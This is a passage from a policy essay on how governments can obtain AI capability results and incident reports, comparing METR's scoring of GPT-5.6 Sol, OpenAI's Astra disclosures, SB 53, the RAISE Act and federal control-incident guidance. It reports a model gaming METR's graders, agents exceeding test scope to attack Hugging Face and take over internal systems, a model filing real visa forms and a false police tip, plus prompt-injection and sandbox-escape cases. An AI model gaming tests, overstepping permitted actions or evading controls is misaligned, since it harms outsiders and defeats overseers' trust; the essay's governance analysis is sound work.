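METR's attempt to test GPT-5.6 Sol shows how little a regulator can learn from a score alone. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon" by giving the model software tasks of varying length and finding the length at which it succeeds half the time. The length of a task is the time a skilled human would need to complete it.

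GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model that METR (2026) had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR chose to score these attempts.

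| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lower figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and translates the higher one into nearly seven working weeks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier scored at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol ranks either somewhat below it or far above it. Leaving out the cheating does not settle the matter, because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time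 work.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. Its tasks were already too short for the best models, since only five of the 228 would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but it based this on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It used the same indirect evidence for its judgment about automated research.

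A company could truthfully report any one of these figures and still leave the government with the wrong idea. Which figure matters most depends on what the government wants to know. A labour ministry interested in how much programming the model can do without cheating would probably look at the lowest one. An agency worried about hacking would learn more from the cheating rate and a few transcripts than from any of the three estimates, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is a small demonstration of hacking skill.

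METR wrote even this unusually frank report under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidentiality and changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A government with the power to demand the results would not need the company's permission to draw conclusions from them.

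### What the order has to specify

Choices other than the scoring rule can also change a result, so an order should require the company to state at least five things about each test.

The duty would first cover the exact version of the model tested. A model changes throughout training, and a developer may have several versions in use at once. METR tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual restrictions. If a company tests an early version and releases a later one, the earlier score may understate the released model's capabilities.

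The company also has to say which tools the model had. OpenAI found that Astra can discover unknown security flaws and exploit them "with the right tools and access". The same model would do much worse without a command line or a way to run code.

The duty would also cover how hard the company tried to get the model to perform, which researchers call elicitation. This includes the wording of the prompts, any extra training for the task, the number of attempts and the computing budget for each one. A company can get a reassuringly low score by not trying very hard. METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect even the rate of cheating. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers include some of this information when reporting on biological risks, such as the software built around the model, any fine-tuning,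 and the size and expertise of the testing team.

An order must also require developers to report whether safeguards were on or off during testing. Some of the hacking results that OpenAI published for Astra came from a special access programme for cybersecurity work, and the company notes that they do not reflect the default public version. A government can use results with safeguards on to estimate what ordinary users can do, and results with them off to see what could happen if someone stole the model or the company ran it internally without them.

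The order should require developers to report results under every reasonable scoring rule when the choice of rule makes a large difference. It should also require them to disclose where the test questions came from. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The perfect score could have reflected memory as well as skill, and it could not show how much harder a test the model might have passed.

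These requirements would make it harder for a company to mislead a regulator with a true number, though a determined company could still find a way to mislead. Testers also change their methods often, so a detailed form can become outdated. The agency could reduce this problem by asking companies to describe the conditions of whatever tests they ran, instead of prescribing particular tests.

### Suspicion or finding

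A duty to report risk-threshold judgments needs a trigger, and the case of Astra shows why the choice of trigger matters. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

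On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence "preliminary". On 1 September, the company said it believed that Astra met the threshold. If OpenAI had kept quiet in August, a duty to report only findings could have left the government uninformed for up to 26 days while the company continued to develop a model that it suspected could break into critical systems. OpenAI would also have controlled the length of the delay, because a company can always run another test before it calls something a finding.

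Developers should have to tell the government about a suspected capability if the suspicion is strong enough to make them change their own plans. Before it was certain, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses for risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

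A good objection to requiring companies to report whatever they "cannot rule out" is that the phrase describes what a company does not know, and a company that has barely tested a model can rule out very little. The agency would receive so many standard disclaimers that the one serious warning might go unread. Lawyers would also soon learn which words create an obligation and advise staff to avoid them.

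A duty to disclose capabilities should depend on events that an agency can check afterwards. These could include a test result above a level the company set in advance, or a decision to add precautions because the model may have reached a threshold. Either would have covered Astra in early August, at least if OpenAI had set such levels for its tests. With the second trigger, a company might put off a sensible precaution to avoid reporting it. I expect that would be rare if the first report were short, confidential and marked as provisional, with the full evidence due some weeks later.

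### Attempts in the United States

American governments have tried three ways of getting this kind of information, and only California's is both compulsory and in force.

| | Commerce Department's proposed rule (2024) | California's SB 53 (2025) | Federal executive order (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Yes, but it never took effect | Yes | No |
| Trigger | A very large training run or computing cluster, including planned ones | Release of a model; a regular schedule for internal use | The developer's choice to take part |
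| What the government gets | Answers to detailed questions, including test results | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk | Access to the model itself |
| Models the company never releases | Covered | Covered by confidential summaries | Outside the pre-release access period |

The first attempt began with President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. It told the Commerce Department to require ongoing reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order relied on the legal authority of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information to assess whether American industry can support national defence. On 26 January 2024, the department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified.

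In September 2024 the department proposed turning that single survey into a standing duty. Under the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), a company would have had to email the department every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. A very large computing cluster would also have triggered this requirement. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover training activities, the security of the model and the results of red-team testing, in which testers act as adversaries to look for a system's flaws. The department particularly wanted to know about tests related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

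The proposal was better designed to reveal capabilities than its focus on computation suggests. It covered a model from the planning of its training run, so a company could not avoid reporting by keeping the model in-house. It also defined a dual-use model by what the model could do without safeguards, which prevented a company from arguing that its model was harmless because it refused bad requests. The department planned to use a type of survey that the Office of Management and Budget had already approved, so the limit of nine recipients that probably constrains the FTC would not have delayed it. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year responding.

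The proposed rule's main weakness was that it left much of the reports' content undecided. Kolt and colleagues had already noted that Biden's order did not specify exactly what the reports should contain. The proposed rule listed topics but left the questions for later, so a company might have satisfied it with scores alone unless officials knew what to ask. The use of a defence law also influenced the department's reasons. It said it needed test results to judge whether the military and its suppliers could rely on these models and whether adversaries could misuse them. That is a plausible reason to ask about hacking ability, but a less natural one to ask about harm to a foreign health agency.

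The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Its mandate came from Biden's order. That order was revoked in January 2025, according to Voxlogue's *Trump signs AI Executive Order creating frontier model framework and cybersecurity clearinghouse*. A later president could issue a similar order, as long as Congress keeps the necessary powers in force, but a successor could revoke it just as easily.

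The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. In that report, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they generally have to explain the redactions and must keep the full text for five years. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents.

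The law handles internal models separately, requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. That seems a fair tradeoff, since a confidential summary can include details that a company would have cut from a public one.

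SB 53 would have been too slow for Astra. Giving a model to outside testers does not count as deploying it, so no public report would have been due in August. The confidential summary might have come up to three months later, or even later if the company had set its own schedule. The required content is also limited. The law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. It requires summaries but does not specify that they include tools, elicitation or scoring rules. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage a company from quoting only the most flattering of three scores. But a company would not have to report a sharp rise in the speed of AI research unless it linked that rise to a catastrophe.

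The federal order of June 2026 relies on the government's own testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an abandoned draft set the period at 90 days.

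Access has an advantage over reports because officials can choose the tools, the effort and the scoring rule. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but as the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. The scheme covers only hacking, and 30 days is a short time to test a model whose developer took several weeks to reach a firm view. The access period is also tied to a planned release, so it would not have covered the research model in the Hugging Face break-in. Developers may consult the government about models under development but are not required to.

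The framework that followed in August is hard for outsiders to assess. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art", and that it excludes open models, which anyone can download. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) added that only participating companies would get the details. Classifying a hacking test is reasonable, since a developer that knew the questions could train for them, but this does not justify classifying the rules on who takes part. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. A duty to report results would be neither, but it would need a legal basis outside the order.

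### Who should receive what

A single report for every audience would either give the government too little information or reveal too much to competitors. Kolt, Anderljung and their co-authors, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed sending different information to different recipients. Only the government would receive details of how a company builds and deploys its models. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to other developers and to independent experts in universities and civil society. Developers would receive these reports only if they contributed their own.

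They would also let companies share information about especially dangerous capabilities with only some government agencies. Other developers and experts could get versions without the company's name, while suitably secure agencies would know which company each report concerned. An anonymous notice about the first of Irregular's faulty tests might have led the next developer to check its own test environment.

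The paper admits that its categories overlap, which is awkward for capabilities in particular. The line between them follows commercial sensitivity more than danger. In the biology list, only government receives information about a model's general scientific ability, while all three groups receive the results of tests on weapons-related abilities. The paper requires the experts to have strong information security and recognises that reports could fall into the wrong hands. For a dangerous result, it would still be safer to tell other developers only that a model had passed a certain kind of test and under what conditions, and to share the method only with a suitable agency. The scheme also leaves out the maintainers of flawed software, who matter for hacking because they can fix the flaws. When Astra found two unknown vulnerabilities during a test, OpenAI began disclosing them to the maintainers.

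Kolt and his co-authors warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. Changing who receives the disclosures would not solve this problem. SB 53 is open to it because the law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that assesses nothing has nothing to summarise. California limits the problem by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing these risks, including those from internal use. An order could go further by requiring each company to list the dangerous capabilities it did not test for and explain why.

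## Which events count as reportable incidents

A company has to report an event only if it fits the legal definition of an incident, and the definitions in use differ so much that an event can clearly count under one and not under another. US federal agencies have written a broad definition, but companies apply it voluntarily. The US states and the European Union, which can compel reports, have narrower definitions that mostly require serious harm.

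### The definitions compared

The federal definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) published in October 2026 together with two security agencies, CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the NSA (the National Security Agency). The document defines a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator set to define the task or to ensure human oversight. The limits can be implicit, so an agent can breach a rule that nobody wrote down. The event can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable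 or imminent risk of one.

California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this means any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or copies them, and a death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
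- Loss of control of a frontier model causes a death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk must meet the law's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

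New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. The amending bill from the New York State Assembly (2026), as introduced in January, has the same four categories in almost the same words. The governor signed the amendment in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois passed SB 315 in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the law is modelled in significant part on those two states' laws. The Illinois definition of an incident probably follows theirs too, and the comparisons below assume it does.

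Article 3 of the EU AI Act of 2024 defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

| Definition | Actual harm? | Minimum severity | Uninstructed act by the model? | Effects outside the company? |
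|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal control incident | Not required | The agent's actions must be "significant" | Required | Not required |
| Federal near-miss | Not required | Foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident | Only the risk of one | Not required |
| States: stolen or altered weights | Required | One death or bodily injury | Not required | Not required |
| States: catastrophic harm | Required | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not required | Not required, but almost certain at this scale |
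| States: loss of control | Required | One death or bodily injury | Probably required, but the laws do not define "loss of control" | Not required |
| States: deception of the developer | Not required | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably required | Not required |
| EU serious incident | Required, but a breach of rights is enough | "Serious" harm, except for breaches of rights | Not required | Not required, but usual |

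The state thresholds lead to odd results. A developer would have to report losing control of a model if one person broke a finger, but would not have to report a model that stole $900 million without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer. A regulator might argue that such a theft still counts as harm from a catastrophic risk, because the same behaviour could have cost over a billion dollars. But a company would have good grounds to disagree, because a risk of billion-dollar damage has not really materialised if the damage came to much less.

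California's legislature also wrote that timely incident reports would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged. The law's definition of an incident will probably limit that help, because three of its four categories apply only after someone has been hurt or the damage is enormous. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of an incident. In New York, the office that runs the scheme can use its annual reports to recommend changes to any part of the law.

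### AI as the source of an incident

The federal agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. US law already defined a cybersecurity incident as an event that actually or imminently endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate laws or security policies.

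An event can be both a control incident and a cyberattack. OpenAI's agents were the source of the break-in at Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's servers were the target. But a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that operate physical equipment, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation. AI can also take part in a cyberattack without a control incident. For example, when a criminal uses a model to write more convincing phishing messages, the model is doing what its user wants. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), prepared for a NIST workshop in May, lists this role for AI.

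MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering adding two parts to its main incident-response guidance, one on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that may cause harm.

Prompt injection is hard to classify. An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. The federal guidance treats the agent's resulting actions as instructed because an adversary directed them, and it treats actions caused by a deliberately planted backdoor in the model the same way. The agencies therefore do not regard such actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

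Hoefer (2026) defends this approach in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. He argues that an attack by an outsider and an agent crossing a boundary by itself may produce similar headlines but are very different events with different remedies. A company that has suffered a prompt injection needs to stop its agents from following outsiders' instructions, while one whose agent crossed a boundary unprompted may need to change how it trains or contains the model.

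TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. The author is concerned with organisations that could become victims, and has the better argument on reporting. A company often will not know on the first day whether an agent was following a hidden instruction. If its duty to report depended on the answer, it could delay reporting while staff searched the transcripts, but the victim needs the same warning either way. The distinction would do less harm if companies reported first and classified the cause later.

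The meaning of "primary cause" can also be disputed. Suppose a hidden instruction tells an agent to email a confidential file, and the agent turns off the company's logging to do so. The instruction did not tell it to turn off logging, so doing that could be a control incident even though sending the file would not be.

### Six cases

The table below applies the definitions to three events from 2026 and three hypothetical ones. The EU column shows only whether each event fits the definition of a serious incident, not whether the Act applied to the model involved at the time.

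| Event | Federal guidance | California, New York and probably Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Control incident: they attacked a real company outside the scope of their test | Probably not: no known injury or billion-dollar damage, but the deception category is arguable | Uncertain: depends on how serious the damage was and what data the agents reached |
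| Anthropic model files visa applications | Control incident if the filings were "significant" | No: no known injury, catastrophic damage or deception of Anthropic | Probably not: no known serious harm |
| Anthropic model sends police a false homicide tip | Probably a control incident: depends on what the test allowed | No, for the same reasons | Probably not: a spam filter caught the tip |
| Agent leaks data after a prompt injection | Not a control incident, because an adversary directed it, but a cybersecurity incident | No, unless someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic | Possibly: leaking personal data may breach laws that protect fundamental rights |
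| Sandbox blocks an agent's escape attempt | Near-miss, or a control incident if the agent got past another control first | No, unless the agent deceived its developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk | No: no harm resulted |
| Model deceives its developer, but only in a test | Uncertain: the guidance covers tests but sets no rule for those that invite misbehaviour | No if the test was designed to elicit deception; otherwise possibly | No: no harm resulted |

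The Hugging Face attack was the largest known incident of the year, yet OpenAI's lawyers could probably have decided in good faith that California law did not require a report. The deception category would have been the hardest to rule out. The exception for tests probably would not apply, because the agents were taking a hacking test that was not designed to make them deceive OpenAI. A regulator could also describe the message board they improvised as a way around OpenAI's controls. But getting around a control does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone, and the regulator would also have to show that the agents' conduct demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

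Whether the attack on Hugging Face counts as a control incident under the federal definition would depend on the meaning of "uninstructed". It makes more sense to ask whether anyone directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and nobody did. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks the agents were following instructions, but by that reasoning few hacking tests could ever produce a control incident.

The visa case fits the federal definition fairly well, despite its minor consequences. Hoefer explains that Anthropic's model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer thinks this looks a lot like a control incident, and the federal guidance lists unauthorised interactions with outsiders as an example. The remaining doubt is whether filings with so little effect were "significant".

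The homicide tip is harder to classify because the test used real websites. If the task allowed the model to fill in forms on those sites, it is unclear which limit it broke. Most people would say that any sensible operator implicitly forbids lying to the police about a murder. But the definition depends on each operator's own rules, so a company that gives vague instructions may have fewer clear incidents than a careful one. NIST, NSA and CISA do advise companies to define the scope of each task clearly, but following that advice is also voluntary.

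OpenAI probably did not have to report GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's test under this category. The state laws cover deception of the developer that subverts the developer's own controls or monitoring, and the model was exploiting METR's test. The laws' exception for tests designed to elicit deception would not have applied, because METR was measuring software skills.

### Why the definitions disagree

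Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, offer a way to explain these disagreements. They examined incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and rail, and identified seven choices that the designers of a system have to make:

- whether the goal is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable
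- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether to collect safety, rights or security incidents
- how far a risk must develop before someone reports it
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does with a report, from sharing information to taking regulatory action

Most of the differences in the table come from how far a risk must develop before it is reportable. Wei and Heim distinguish four levels. A hazard is a flaw in a system, such as a hacking test whose fictional target has the same name as a real website. A situation arises when the flaw is exposed to the outside world, for instance because someone has left the test connected to the internet. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that did. The states and the EU collect almost only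 harm events, apart from the states' deception category, while the federal agencies want reports well before harm occurs.

The federal agencies also use "near-miss" differently from Wei and Heim, who mean an event that almost caused harm. The agencies mean an event that almost became a control incident, which may itself be harmless. An agent that escapes its sandbox and does no damage would be a near-miss in Wei and Heim's sense but a full control incident under the federal guidance. Comparing near-miss counts under the two definitions would therefore be misleading.

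The definitions treat prompt injection differently because they differ on whether to cover safety, rights or security incidents. The federal definition covers safety failures in which the agent itself departs from its task, so it leaves attacks by outsiders to existing cybersecurity rules. Wei and Heim similarly exclude security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. The EU definition includes breaches of rights whatever their cause, so a data leak is more likely to count under it than under the others.

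How broadly a system can define an incident depends partly on the system's goal and how it is enforced. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely combine learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. A person is less likely to volunteer a mistake to an agency that can fine them for it. The federal guidance is mainly meant for learning. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that voluntary reports should focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and why they happened, not only on the system it compromised. Companies have less to fear from a broad definition in voluntary guidance than in a law with penalties, where they would lobby for a narrow definition and then interpret it narrowly.

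Who reports matters most for incidents that happen inside a company. California and New York both let members of the public report critical safety incidents, which could help when a model injures someone. But an outsider is very unlikely to see a model deceiving its developer in a laboratory, so reporting that kind of incident depends almost entirely on the developer recognising the behaviour and concluding that it increases catastrophic risk. The last two of Wei and Heim's choices, anonymity and what happens after a report, probably affect how willing a company is to report a doubtful case, though they do not change which events fit a definition.

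### How broad the definition should be

OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face attack illustrates how a narrow definition misses warnings. Its agents gained unauthorised internet access in May, and in July they were found to have taken over an internal system. Both events appear to fit the federal definition of a control incident, but neither is known to have hurt anyone or caused serious damage, so state and EU rules would probably not have required OpenAI to report them. A government that heard about them could have asked OpenAI why it was resuming its tests, though this might not have prevented the attack.

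Requiring effects outside the company would also exclude a large share of incidents. According to the TechRadar piece, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents during training or testing between July and October 2026, and about half of them reached an outside party. The author counts over 80 such cases in total. These are rough figures from someone who works in the security industry, but they suggest that about half of the evidence on failed controls comes from incidents with no effect outside the developer.

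A broad definition could lead companies to send so many trivial reports that officials overlook the serious ones. Eighty reports in a few months would not overwhelm a competent agency, but reports of near-misses could, particularly if every failed test counted. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in more than half of OpenAI's tests. If each attack counted as a control incident or a near-miss, a developer that ran thousands of such tests could truthfully file thousands of reports, and the government would learn little more from them than from a single percentage. Some companies might even want to file that many, because a serious incident would be easier to hide among them.

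Other industries collect large numbers of minor reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. But a pilot can usually recognise a bird strike, whereas an engineer has to judge whether an agent compromised an "implicit" policy in a "significant" way. The federal agencies have left a common severity score for future work and ask each organisation to set its own in the meantime. One developer may therefore report an event that another treats as a routine test failure, which would make their reports hard to compare.

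A sensible compromise would compel individual reports of the more serious events and collect the rest in summary form. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), similarly distinguish formally notifying the authorities about a qualifying incident from the continuing exchange of knowledge about safety. A company would file a report whenever an agent got past a control protecting a real system, or acted on an outsider's system without permission, whether or not anyone was hurt. It would report blocked attempts and failed decoy tests periodically, as totals with a description of any new behaviour. Each connected episode would count once, however many agents took part, so the Hugging Face attack would produce one report rather than several hundred.

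A reporting duty triggered only by broken controls would still favour the company with the fewest controls. The second trigger, acting on an outsider's system without permission, avoids that problem because it does not depend on the company's own rules. It would have covered the Hugging Face attack and probably the visa applications. It might still have missed the homicide tip, because the Philadelphia police invited anyone to use the form on their website. A law could close that gap by also covering false statements an agent submits to a public authority.

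## Reporting duties in US states and the federal government's 2026 demands

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain AI incidents. No federal statute does, but in October 2026 the White House told AI companies they had to report incidents anyway. The federal demand covers many more events than the state laws, but only the states can fine a company for not reporting.

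### Who must report, and how quickly

California's SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

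The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state needs only the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, and the developer can amend it later. A company therefore has little excuse to wait until it understands everything, which was the reason OpenAI gave in Australia for its delay.

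Only large developers face penalties. Only California's attorney general can sue them, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty for ignoring it. This could matter if investors fund a start-up's huge training run before it has many customers. The maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit is probably the bigger deterrent.

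New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the original article, so descriptions of the 2025 version are out of date. The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, which probably include those of every major American developer.

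| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Deadline runs from | Discovery of the incident | The point at which the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident occurred |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
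| Who receives normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What becomes public | No individual reports; a yearly anonymised summary goes to the legislature and governor | No individual reports; the office publishes a yearly report on AI safety |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
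| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | Attorney general and, for some provisions, the new office |

PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* summarises New York's deadlines and confidentiality rules, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, gives the penalties. The law firm Davis Polk says the enforcement powers are aimed at large developers, as in California. According to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, the act creates no private right of action, so victims cannot sue under it.

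The bill's sponsors promoted the 72-hour deadline as an improvement on California's 15 days. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* also points to the rule on reasonable belief, which may matter just as much. A company can argue for weeks about whether it has "discovered" a critical safety incident, especially if the answer depends on whether a model deceived its developer. Under New York's rule, the deadline can start while the company still has doubts. The new office, funded by fees on developers, can also issue regulations, which may let it settle some of these disputes in advance.

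Illinois's emergency management and homeland security agency administers SB 315 in consultation with the attorney general, according to the accounting firm KPMG. Illinois modelled its law largely on the other two, so its deadline probably resembles one of theirs.

### The Philadelphia tip under each deadline

The false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police is a useful test of these deadlines because all of its dates are known. The tip probably did not qualify as a critical safety incident in any of the three states. The model may also have fallen below the computing threshold, since The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* identifies it as Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. California encourages but does not require companies to report incidents involving models below that threshold. The table assumes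 that the tip and the model both qualified and that both laws were in force.

The model submitted the tip late on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September, according to the police statement that CBS News covered.

| | Latest date for a report | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency deadline in either state (24 hours) | 29 September | 73 |
| New York's normal deadline (72 hours) | 1 October | 75 |
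| What Anthropic did: told the police | 7 October | 81 |
| California's normal deadline (15 days) | 13 October | 87 |

California's deadline would have fallen six days after Anthropic reported. New York's would have fallen six days before, and meeting it would have shortened the total delay by about 7%. The emergency deadline, two days earlier still, would not have applied because nobody was in danger. A deadline that runs from discovery could not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the incident.

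The same deadlines would have made a much bigger difference in the Australian Medicare case, assuming it also qualified. OpenAI had documented that breach by 12 August. New York would have required a report by 15 August at the latest and California by 27 August, but OpenAI did not write to the Australian agency until 10 September.

A legislature could try to fix slow detection by starting the reporting deadline at the event rather than at its discovery. For the Philadelphia tip, New York's 72 hours would have run out on 21 July and California's 15 days on 2 August, weeks before Anthropic knew it had anything to report. Such a rule would give companies a strong reason to monitor their agents, but it would punish a company that searched its old records carefully, because everything it found would already be overdue. A fairer rule would require developers to review their transcripts within a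 set time and keep the reporting deadline tied to discovery.

SB 53 comes close to allowing this. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they identify critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can sue them for not following it. If Anthropic had promised in its framework to check test transcripts for them every week, a two-month lapse could itself have been a violation. But each company writes its own framework and could word its promises vaguely, which would make them harder to break.

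Faster review might still not have caught the tip, because a monitoring tool that looked only for broken instructions could have missed a polite message to the police. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms.

Even a prompt report might not have reached the Philadelphia police. California's Office of Emergency Services may forward reports to the state's legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. A city police department in Pennsylvania does not clearly fall into any of these categories, and SB 53 does not separately require the developer to tell the victim. Anthropic could therefore have complied fully with California's law without anyone telling the police.

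### What California has received

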